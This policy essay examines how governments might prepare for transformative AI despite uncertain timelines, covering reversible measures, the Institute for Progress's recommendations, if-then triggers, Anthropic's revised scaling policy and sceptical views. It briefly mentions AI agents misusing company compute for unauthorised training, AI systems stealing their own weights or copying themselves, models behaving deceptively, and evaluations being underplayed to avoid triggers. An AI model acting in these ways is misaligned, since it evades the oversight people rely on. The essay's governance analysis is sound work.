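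The example also leaves out the option of waiting for a signal before acting. Suppose a government that waits still pays 15 but averts only 30 of the 50 because it starts late. At a 35% probability of early arrival, waiting is worth 5.25 on average, while acting now is worth 2.5 if none of the money can be recovered. Acting now is better only if the probability is above about 43%, or above 13% if the government can recover 12. Ord's 10% would then be too low to justify starting even the reversible measure now. But if the response takes longer than the warning allows, waiting averts nothing and the thresholds return to 30% and 8%. The case for starting now therefore depends more on how well a late response would work than on the date.

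### Three kinds of reversibility

A measure is financially reversible if the institution can recover what it spent, or stop before it has spent much. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of spending that is hard to recover, because boats built only for fishing have few other uses. Governments usually make measures financially reversible by paying in stages, so they can stop before paying next year's salaries even though they can't reclaim last year's.

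Legal reversibility depends on who can end a measure and how. A minister can often withdraw an order alone, but repealing a law takes a majority in parliament. A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to renew it. A law that a majority could repeal may still survive for decades if the people who benefit from it are well organised.

A measure is reversible in practice if ending it returns the world to roughly where it was. A company that moved its laboratory abroad to escape a rule may not come back when the rule ends. A pause with a fixed end date is easy to reverse in law, but a competitor that kept working during it may stay ahead for good.

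The table applies these ideas to seven measures. The times are rough estimates for a national government using its ordinary procedures, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two. Under a standby contract, the government pays a supplier to keep capacity, such as computing power or a vaccine production line, ready for later use. Tools for verifying agreements let one party check what another is doing with its AI chips.

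| Measure | Time to start | Time to stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Months for a small team, one to two years for a full one | Months, as contracts end | Test methods, records and trained people, many of whom leave for industry |
| Standby contracts | Months to negotiate, then days or weeks to use | The end of the contract, often a year | Little, apart from the fees already paid |
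| Pre-drafted legislation | Months to draft, then weeks to pass in an emergency | None before enactment | A text that needs regular updating |
| Laws with expiry dates | A year or more | Automatic, unless legislators renew the law | Companies' compliance systems, and pressure to renew |
| Reporting duties | One to two years, including detailed rules | Months, or longer if repeal needs a new law | Everything that companies have already disclosed |
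| Tools for verifying agreements | Several years | Under a year for research funding, longer for installed devices | Designs and expertise |
| A temporary pause | Days for one company, a year or more for a verified agreement between countries | Days to restart computers, months to rebuild research teams | Lost progress, and a lead for anyone who didn't pause |

Some measures that are easy to reverse take a long time to set up. A government could end its funding for verification tools within a year, but if it hasn't begun the research, it can't get the tools in an emergency, however much it spends. Pre-drafted legislation is easy to abandon and can save months, yet it gets surprisingly little attention.

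The drawback of a protection that is easy to remove is that it may disappear just before people need it. A new government could cut the evaluation team in 2029 because nothing had happened, and companies may put off complying with a law they expect to lapse. An expiry date therefore suits a strict rule that is worth having only if transformative AI arrives early. It suits a testing centre much less, because evaluators improve with experience and a centre that closes every few years would keep losing them.

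### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support the development of tools that would let countries "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded in August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They make 23 recommendations, which they describe as "low-regret".

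For Fist and colleagues, pacing means deciding in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and then, if companies cross that threshold, giving them incentives to move staff and computing power elsewhere. The companies could work on safety instead, or on spreading the AI that already exists. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for a general audience, admit that they aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They therefore propose preparations that should be worthwhile either way, and set five criteria for them:

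- Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- Avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
- Avoid creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

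The low-cost criterion is close to a definition of a robust measure. But none of the five criteria covers whether the government could end the measure later. The word "irreversible" describes only the harm, so a recommendation can meet all five and still be very hard to undo.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas:

| Area | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about automated AI research | 2 | Companies publish how much research they delegate to AI |
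| Government capacity | 3 | More money for the federal AI testing centre |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a period of very rapid progress |
| Verification technology | 6 | A data centre whose use outsiders can check |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases |
| A longer American lead over China | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Shared guidelines with China |

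Three of the recommendations show how much they differ in reversibility.

Fist and colleagues want Congress to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, by giving it at least $84 million a year. An earlier proposal from the Institute for Progress paired that budget with 184 staff. CAISI would also place staff inside AI companies and advise senior officials directly. The plan does well on most of the criteria. It would slow nobody down, and the government needs people who understand AI systems even if automated research disappoints. Three years of funding would cost $252 million. Given a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in that period, the spending would pay for itself if CAISI then prevented about $2.5 billion of damage. Congress could also stop after one year. The plan is weakest on misuse, because CAISI would have contracts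 with the companies it examined, including some that subsidised their safety teams, and might become reluctant to criticise them.

At present, a country that wanted to check a rival's promise to limit AI research would need intrusive inspections or would have to insist on shutting data centres down. A consortium could develop better verification tools, which could make narrower agreements possible. For example, a meter could record a data centre's power use to indicate what kind of work the chips were doing, or an automatic system could rerun a small sample of the work to check whether the owner had described it honestly. None of these tools is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

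Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI and industry jointly lead a consortium to develop them, with shared test hardware and prizes funded by philanthropists. In the most ambitious competition, each team would run a small cluster of AI chips under a mock agreement. Teams could win by breaking the agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken it.

The proposal fits the criteria well. It targets dangerous uses of computing power rather than AI in general, and it protects cautious companies by letting them check that rivals keep to the same limits. It is also easy to stop. A test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, and the sponsors of a simple prize pay nothing if nobody solves the problem. A government could also misuse tools for monitoring data centres by turning them to other kinds of surveillance, a risk that largely depends on whether the designers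 can keep customers' data private. The tools may also arrive too late, so Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to prepare to monitor foreign data centres by other means, including satellite images and records of chip sales.

**More electricity.** Fist and colleagues want Congress to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines because they expect data centres to need much more power. They cite a projection that data centres will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024. A new transmission line takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. They blame policy choices for much of that time and think Congress could shorten it. At the current average, a line begun today would open in about 2036, too late for nearly all the early scenarios.

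A transmission line is among the hardest public works to reverse. It could still pass the low-cost criterion, because homes and factories could use the electricity if AI companies didn't. Fist and colleagues also propose an insurance pool, funded by data centre developers, to protect other customers if a promised data centre never opens. The pool would shift the loss from the public to the developers, but the money spent on the line still couldn't be recovered.

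The larger problem is that extra electricity helps companies do all kinds of AI research, including the kind that worries Fist and colleagues. They argue that a longer lead over China would give the United States more time to manage the risks. They put the current lead at about eight months and think better policy might stretch it beyond two years. But a longer lead makes the world safer only if the leading companies use the time for safety, and the electricity proposal doesn't require that. It looks like industrial policy that might be worthwhile for other reasons, and it belongs in a separate category from the first two recommendations.

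### Are reversible measures too weak?

The measures that are easiest to undo may do too little if transformative AI arrives early. A testing centre can report that a model is dangerous but can't make it safe. Fist and colleagues call their $84 million a minimum and say that managing a response to automated research would probably take substantially more. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they describe wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They see this as a reason to begin at once and favour measures governments can carry out quickly.

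Cybersecurity shows how large the gap can be. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that by the end of the year Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. On that estimate, the United States had about four months to prepare. Among other defences, they recommend a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software. Some of the patches would help early on, but most would arrive long after the models they were meant to defend against.

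The best reply is that weak measures make stronger ones faster to put in place. Suppose a verified pause would take 30 months to set up from scratch: 18 to develop the monitoring tools, six to draft the law and negotiate, and six to install the equipment. A government that has already finished the first two steps needs only six more months. With a year's warning, it could set up the pause in time, while a government starting from scratch could not, even though neither had restricted anything beforehand.

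Preparation of this kind can be worthwhile even when the probability of a warning, *p*, is very low. Suppose it costs 1 and lets the government spend 15 after a warning to avert a loss of 50. The government spends the 15 only if the warning comes, so preparing is worthwhile if *p* × 35 > 1, which means *p* must be above about 3%.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says that its research on advanced AI commonly finds that institutions have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it starts. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, an essay on military and economic strategy, argues that governments that won't change course today can still write plans for doing so in case mounting risks later force them to. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in how governments regulate the industry, thinks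 that the Institute for Progress's measures would give countries more options. These are judgements about planning rather than evidence that prepared governments have responded faster to AI.

Vaccine manufacturing is a more concrete case. Fist and colleagues want Congress to pay for "warm-base" factories, which stay ready between emergencies so that they can quickly make treatments for a new disease. A warm factory doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it lets the government start production once scientists have a treatment, without first building a plant.

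The reply holds only if the warning comes early enough. If it comes three months before the event, a government that needs six months to act will be too late, and only measures already in force will help. Someone who expects warnings that short has good reason to prefer Plan A's restrictions, despite their drawbacks. Preparation is a much stronger option for those who expect a year or more, provided that officials recognise the warning and agree on what it means in time to act.

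## The case for agreeing triggers in advance

Even a well-prepared government can lose its warning time to argument. If a testing institute reports that a new model can run cyberattacks unaided, ministers may spend months disputing whether the test was fair, whether the danger justifies the cost and which department should pay. People who favour triggers want to settle most of this beforehand by agreeing on an indicator value and what the government will do when AI reaches it.

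### If-then commitments

Triggers for AI are usually what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until those safeguards are in place. Karnofsky helped METR work out the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

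His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The triggering capability, which he calls a tripwire, is advising a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. A company whose model can do this may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

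People can support a trigger without agreeing on when it will be reached. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than some tests. This is the main attraction of triggers, because credible forecasts are decades apart. Triggers also give engineers something to plan for. Anthropic reported that its security and testing teams had to hire much faster to have the next level of safeguards ready in time.

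In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky reserves triggers for safeguards that are costly or need long preparation, because developers can adopt the cheap ones now. He also looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. His six candidates are two kinds of help with weapons, two kinds of help with cyberattacks, much cheaper mass persuasion, and AI research automation. He thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by reacting to them. AI-assisted fraud, for example, might not qualify for a trigger, since banks would probably strengthen their defences after the first incidents.

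### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger that officials can act on without reopening the whole argument needs six parts. The table uses the example of a government that wants to secure hospital and power networks before AI can do month-long projects.

| Part | What people have to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure, and how | The best model's 50% time horizon, from two independent testers |
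| Value | The level that starts the action | 28 hours |
| Responsible body | Who declares that AI has reached the value, and who then acts | The national testing institute declares it, and the interior ministry acts |
| Action | What happens, with money and legal powers approved beforehand | The ministry spends a reserved fund on securing the networks |
| Response time | How long the action takes to work | 18 months |
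| Exit condition | When the action ends | Two annual reviews in a row find that the protection isn't worth its cost |

Karnofsky's weapons example includes a capability, a rough value and an action. It leaves open who would enforce the commitment. A pause would end once the safeguards were ready, but the example includes no condition for lifting the safeguards.

The indicator is usually the hardest part of a trigger to get right. Ideally, testers would ask two groups of amateurs to make a biological weapon, one with the model's help and one without, and compare their success. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can approximate it by asking the groups to produce a harmless pathogen that is about as hard to make. Even this is slow and expensive, so developers have mostly relied on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from being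 able to help an amateur make a weapon, but passing is only weak evidence that it can.

Karnofsky wants each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test anyone could run within about a year. Once a model passes it, no practical test remains that could rule out the dangerous capability, so he thinks developers should act as though the model has it. He also suggests a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests show the capability is near rather than when it has clearly arrived.

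### How early the trigger has to come

The size of the buffer depends on the response time and the doubling time. Let *D* be the danger level, *T* the trigger level, *R* the response time and *d* the doubling time. If the action starts when the time horizon reaches *T*, the horizon will have grown to *T* × 2^(*R*/*d*) by the time the action works. Setting this equal to *D* gives

*T* = *D* / 2^(*R*/*d*)

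Suppose the danger level is 167 hours, roughly a working month. The number is illustrative, since nobody has shown that AI becomes dangerous at that point. The table gives the trigger levels for response times of 18 months and six months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Trigger with an 18-month response | Trigger with a 6-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | 28 hours | 92 hours |
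| 4 months | 4.5 | 7.4 hours | 59 hours |
| 89 days | 6.2 | 2.3 hours | 40 hours |

In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", the most its tasks could then measure reliably. That was already above two of the three 18-month triggers. The less certain November figure of roughly 40 hours is above all three. From 40 hours, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about 14 months at the slowest of these rates, eight at the middle one and six at the fastest, so an 18-month programme that began today would be late in every case.

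A trigger also goes out of date when the trend changes. METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025), a submission to the American government, gave a time horizon of just over 30 minutes and a trend that pointed to month-long tasks within five years. A government that used this trend to set its trigger at 28 hours would have expected AI to reach it in the summer of 2028. On the November figure, AI reached it in 2026. The trigger would still have been more useful than a fixed start date in 2028, because work would have started well over a year earlier. But if the horizon now doubles every four months, going from 28 to 167 hours takes about ten months, so the 18-month programme would be ready about eight months too late. Whoever owns a trigger has to recalculate it whenever the estimated doubling time changes.

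The rule should also state how to treat measurement error. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both the 7.4-hour and the 28-hour trigger. A ministry that acts only when the whole interval is above the trigger could wait a year longer than one that acts on the central estimate. If officials haven't chosen between these approaches beforehand, they will argue about them during the warning time.

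### How flood planners use triggers

Flood and water planners already use triggers of this kind. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method and tries it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, called its tipping point. For example, a raised dyke might protect a town until the sea has risen by 80 centimetres. They then estimate when this would happen under several climate scenarios, and map the measures that could take over at that point. Finally, they choose what to do first, what to monitor and which values should prompt a move to the next measure. The dyke's 80-centimetre limit is the same in every scenario, even though the estimated date of reaching it differs.

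The best-known plan of this type is Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since the early 1980s, and the Agency didn't want to commit to a replacement before it knew how fast the sea would rise. It set out options for different amounts of sea-level rise and chose ten indicators to monitor, including the mean sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the flood walls and how often the Barrier closes. The Agency sets each decision point by estimating when the existing defences will no longer be good enough and subtracting the years needed to plan and build new ones. It also asks local planners to keep land free for defences that London may need later.

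The Agency holds an interim review every five years and a full one every ten. After the first full review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050, which still left more than 25 years to raise them. It now expects to choose a long-term replacement or upgrade for the Barrier by about 2040 and have it working by 2070.

Officials planning for AI can use the same basic method of working back from the point of failure, preparing the next measure before it is needed, and fixing review dates in advance. But the five-yearly reviews used for the Thames would be much too infrequent. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double 15 times between reviews, growing about 33,000-fold. To keep growth between reviews to a single doubling, officials would have to meet every four months. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that annual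 assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want analysts to track several indicators in real time, more as financial traders do than as technology forecasters usually have.

Errors in the estimated growth rate also matter more when growth is exponential. Suppose the sea rises by a centimetre a year and a new defence takes 30 years to build. If the old one fails at 80 centimetres, work has to start at 50. If the sea turns out to rise twice as fast, the margin doubles to 60 centimetres and work has to start at 20. For AI, halving the doubling time squares the divisor in the formula. With an 18-month response, a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 7 lowers the trigger from 28 hours to less than five.

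People planning for AI also lack a good equivalent of the flood wall. Engineers know how high the wall is, but nobody knows how many hours of autonomous work by AI would overwhelm a country's defences. Unlike the sea, AI companies might change their behaviour to avoid a trigger.

### Triggers that already exist for AI

Several groups have proposed thresholds for AI, though most lack some of the six parts. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports two thresholds from a workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policymaking.

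AI reaches their first threshold when it automates most research and engineering inside an AI company. They define this as the point where the company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This is a weaker version of the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, which uses a comparison with laying off all the engineers. Before this point, developers should fully understand how they train and test their systems, even if AI does much of the work. Developers should also be able to detect AI agents that misuse the company's computers, for example to start an unauthorised training run.

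The second threshold is the ability to improve AI rapidly, for example within a year, to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. An AI meets this threshold only if it could do so with a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By the time an AI meets it, developers should be promptly telling their governments about new catastrophic risks, and their security should be good enough to stop spies, employees or the AI itself from stealing their software.

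Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They suggest things to measure, such as how much code AI agents write on their own, but don't give threshold values or name a body that would declare a threshold crossed. They also estimate that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and conclude that developers should start now. The formula supports this conclusion. With a four-month doubling time, two years is six doublings, so work would have to start at a 64th of the danger level. When a response takes that long to prepare, a trigger adds little and it is simpler to start now.

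China has a more developed system for emergencies, but it deals mainly with incidents that have already happened. In 2025, TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that sort AI security incidents into four levels of severity. The guidelines also divide the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. Officials can use the severity levels to decide how strongly to react to an attack, but the levels come too late to help prevent one.

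*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes filling this gap with if-then commitments. To cover the prevention phase, developers would state in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do at each threshold. They would then run the tests at set intervals to cover the monitoring phase. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework for such commitments in July 2025. Under it, a developer adds protection and oversight when an AI model approaches a "yellow line", and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory.

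The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to including a response time. Companies that follow it define tiers of risk, including at least one that their current models haven't reached, and estimate when a model will reach it. An official who knows that a company expects to reach the next tier in nine months can compare that with the time a response would take.

### Matching the trigger to the problem

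Sarma and colleagues think different policies need different evidence. They want security policy to follow what AI can demonstrably do. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Governments therefore need trusted access to models before release, and staff who can test them. Even with a model that can help design a pathogen, attackers may also need a laboratory, money or physical access.

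Sarma and colleagues would have labour policy respond to observed effects, such as job losses and changes in pay. AI test scores are a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs, and a government that retrains workers too early may train them for the wrong work. They assume that the disruption will take years. If AI instead automated much office work at once, displaced workers might have no comparable jobs to move into. Better unemployment insurance also takes years to legislate and set up, so they want governments to build the system in advance and activate it only in response to changes in the labour market.

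They would not use triggers at all for research funding and training, which should continue whatever the latest forecasts indicate.

These distinctions help in choosing an indicator. A time-horizon trigger might suit a programme to secure computer networks, because AI systems that can work autonomously for longer could make attacks more dangerous, but it would be a poor trigger for unemployment benefits.

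### Why past milestones changed little

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing plans but doubt that tripwires should start a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a result means when it comes, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate.

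*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for pausing AI development that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have now met or nearly met all of them, and the author concludes that companies should pause, as they would have promised to do had they adopted these conditions in 2020.

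Neither argument is a test of agreed triggers, since no government had promised to do anything when AI passed a law exam. The history does show that a striking result rarely produces action on its own, which is the problem triggers are meant to solve. It also shows how easily people can choose a threshold that turns out to matter less than they expected. Anthropic made this mistake with an early threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level originally set, didn't justify stricter safeguards.

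Gaming is a more serious problem. Once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, GPT-4 may have seen questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, in training. When researchers hid one of the answer options, it guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a popular ranking, rather than the version it released.

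In both cases the distortion made AI look better. A trigger that leads to expensive safeguards gives companies the opposite incentive, to make their models look weaker or to avoid declaring that a model has reached the threshold. They could do this without cheating, because a model may fail a task and then succeed with a better prompt or extra tools, so a half-hearted test can make it look safe. Karnofsky therefore wants skilled testers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they can from a model. Sarma and colleagues favour evaluators outside the companies who use secret test questions and replace them regularly.

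### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic adopted the best-known set of if-then commitments in 2023. Its policy required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and committed the company to pausing development or release if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the general pledge to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because it believes the risk to society depends on every leading developer. It argues that if it stopped development while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

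Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic comes to believe that it has lost its lead. Second, if all its relevant competitors can already make such a case, it will delay as long as it takes to match their safety. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition. But METR compared the models with their own recent history rather than with 2018–2024, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model counts as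 highly capable.

Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself measured whether its models had reached a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

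Karnofsky led the revision and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of its models reaching the next thresholds within two years. In his view, the company could not by then have protected the models against state-backed thieves without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its business almost as much as a pause would. He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic adopted stricter weapons-related safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks other companies and governments would see a pause on such evidence as a false alarm.

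In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic objected that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic employees had told this critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that his 2024 paper had suggested escape clauses for companies whose rivals didn't follow the same rules. The critic replied that the original policy should then have stated that condition. This seems right, because employees and governments would plan differently around a promise to pause than around a promise to pause only if everyone else does.

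By July, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy. One gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

The episode is strong evidence against relying on voluntary triggers that require a company to take action that would hurt it. Anthropic acknowledged that no competitor had yet forced the choice, but thought this likely enough to change its policy in advance. A parliament could also change a trigger set in law, but only in public and with a majority.

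Karnofsky credits the older policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into giving weapons advice, because many teams had to work towards the same standard. He helped to run the policy, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is also frank about its failures.

### Triggers that start a review

Defenders of triggers can accept most of these criticisms if reaching the value starts a review instead of an automatic response. Anthropic made this change to its self-copying threshold in 2024, turning it into a "checkpoint" at which the company would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider any plan based on a late date if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

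A review can take account of circumstances that nobody foresaw, but it can also become a way to do nothing. A deadline and a default action would reduce that risk. For example, the testing institute might have 30 days to publish its assessment, after which the prepared action would begin unless a minister gave public reasons for stopping it. The institute should not have to pay for the action, because that would give it a reason to report a low number.

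Shifting the burden of proof can also help. Since 2024, Anthropic has required its staff to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold, rather than relying on tests chosen in advance. Under such a rule, a weak or missing test counts against the company. Someone whom others trust still has to judge that case, and Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that if-then commitments would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. California took a step towards regulation in January 2026, when it began requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, though each developer writes its own.

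Triggers are also easier to stick to when the action they require has few drawbacks. Anthropic feared that pausing alone would let its rivals take the lead, but a government can hire more testers when the time horizon reaches a certain level without losing any advantage to its competitors. Automatic triggers therefore suit preparations with few drawbacks, while restrictions that would do a lot of harm if imposed by mistake are better decided by review.

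Reviews do use up warning time. If a review takes two months, the response time in the earlier example rises from 18 months to 20, and with a four-month doubling time the trigger falls from 7.4 hours to 5.2. A government can more than make up for this by doing the cheap preparations first. If these preparations cut the remaining response time to six months, including the review, the trigger for the expensive decision rises to 59 hours. With models at roughly 40 hours, a government that had already prepared would have about two months before it had to start that review.

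## The case for waiting for observable effects

A trigger set on the time horizon reacts to what AI can do in a test. People who prefer to wait want governments to react to what AI does in hospitals, offices and banks, because test scores can rise for years before much changes there. They object to costly or restrictive measures based on a forecast, but not to all preparation.

### From invention to everyday use

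*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of this view. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They separate four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new habits, new laws and different kinds of organisation. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in invention, but people feel the effects during adoption and diffusion.

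Advocates of waiting cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from practice, but that took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times. In medicine, the software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.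 Much of what workers know is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn how each industry, or even each organisation, works.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve quickly. A new model's performance therefore neither supports nor refutes their view, which makes it hard to test in the short term. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. METR's November finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes that concession more important than it was in 2025, though METR measured a speed-up in research that people still direct.

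The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to the electricity comparison, since electric motors changed factories but didn't do research into better motors.

### Resilience instead of forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge the probability *p* in the argument for early preparation. In a July 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: similar past cases, calculation from a reliable theory, or personal judgement. Car insurers have past cases, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid from theory and thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have only judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic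 government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on that basis.

They were writing about extinction, but Ord's 10% chance of transformative AI within three years is also a judgement. In the earlier example, a £500 million programme was worthwhile at any probability *p* above 5%. If reasonable people put *p* anywhere from 1% to 30%, the calculation won't settle their dispute. But a government that rejects the programme is also making a judgement, because it is acting as if *p* were below 5%.

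Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the money on resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret" because those measures should help however AI develops. Examples include technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. The fourth group, which includes releasing models openly and having several competing regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

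Most of the first three groups would also satisfy someone who wants reversible or robust measures. The main dispute is over restrictions, such as licences for AI developers or limits on computing power, which Narayanan and Kapoor would accept only with much stronger evidence of harm.

### How much reaches the customer

Adoption figures give this view some support. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that about 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% said yes to the same question in July 2026. The share of firms using AI rose by about a fifth in those eight months, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would have quadrupled.

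The survey counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor show how much this matters with figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Software development is a harder test, because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They couldn't assign AI tools at random, so they matched each developer who adopted one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-adopters would have been riskier, since many non-adopters may use AI privately. The economists also ran the comparison on coding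 tools without AI, to check that the method didn't produce effects by itself.

The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the developer produces | Output after adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
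| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

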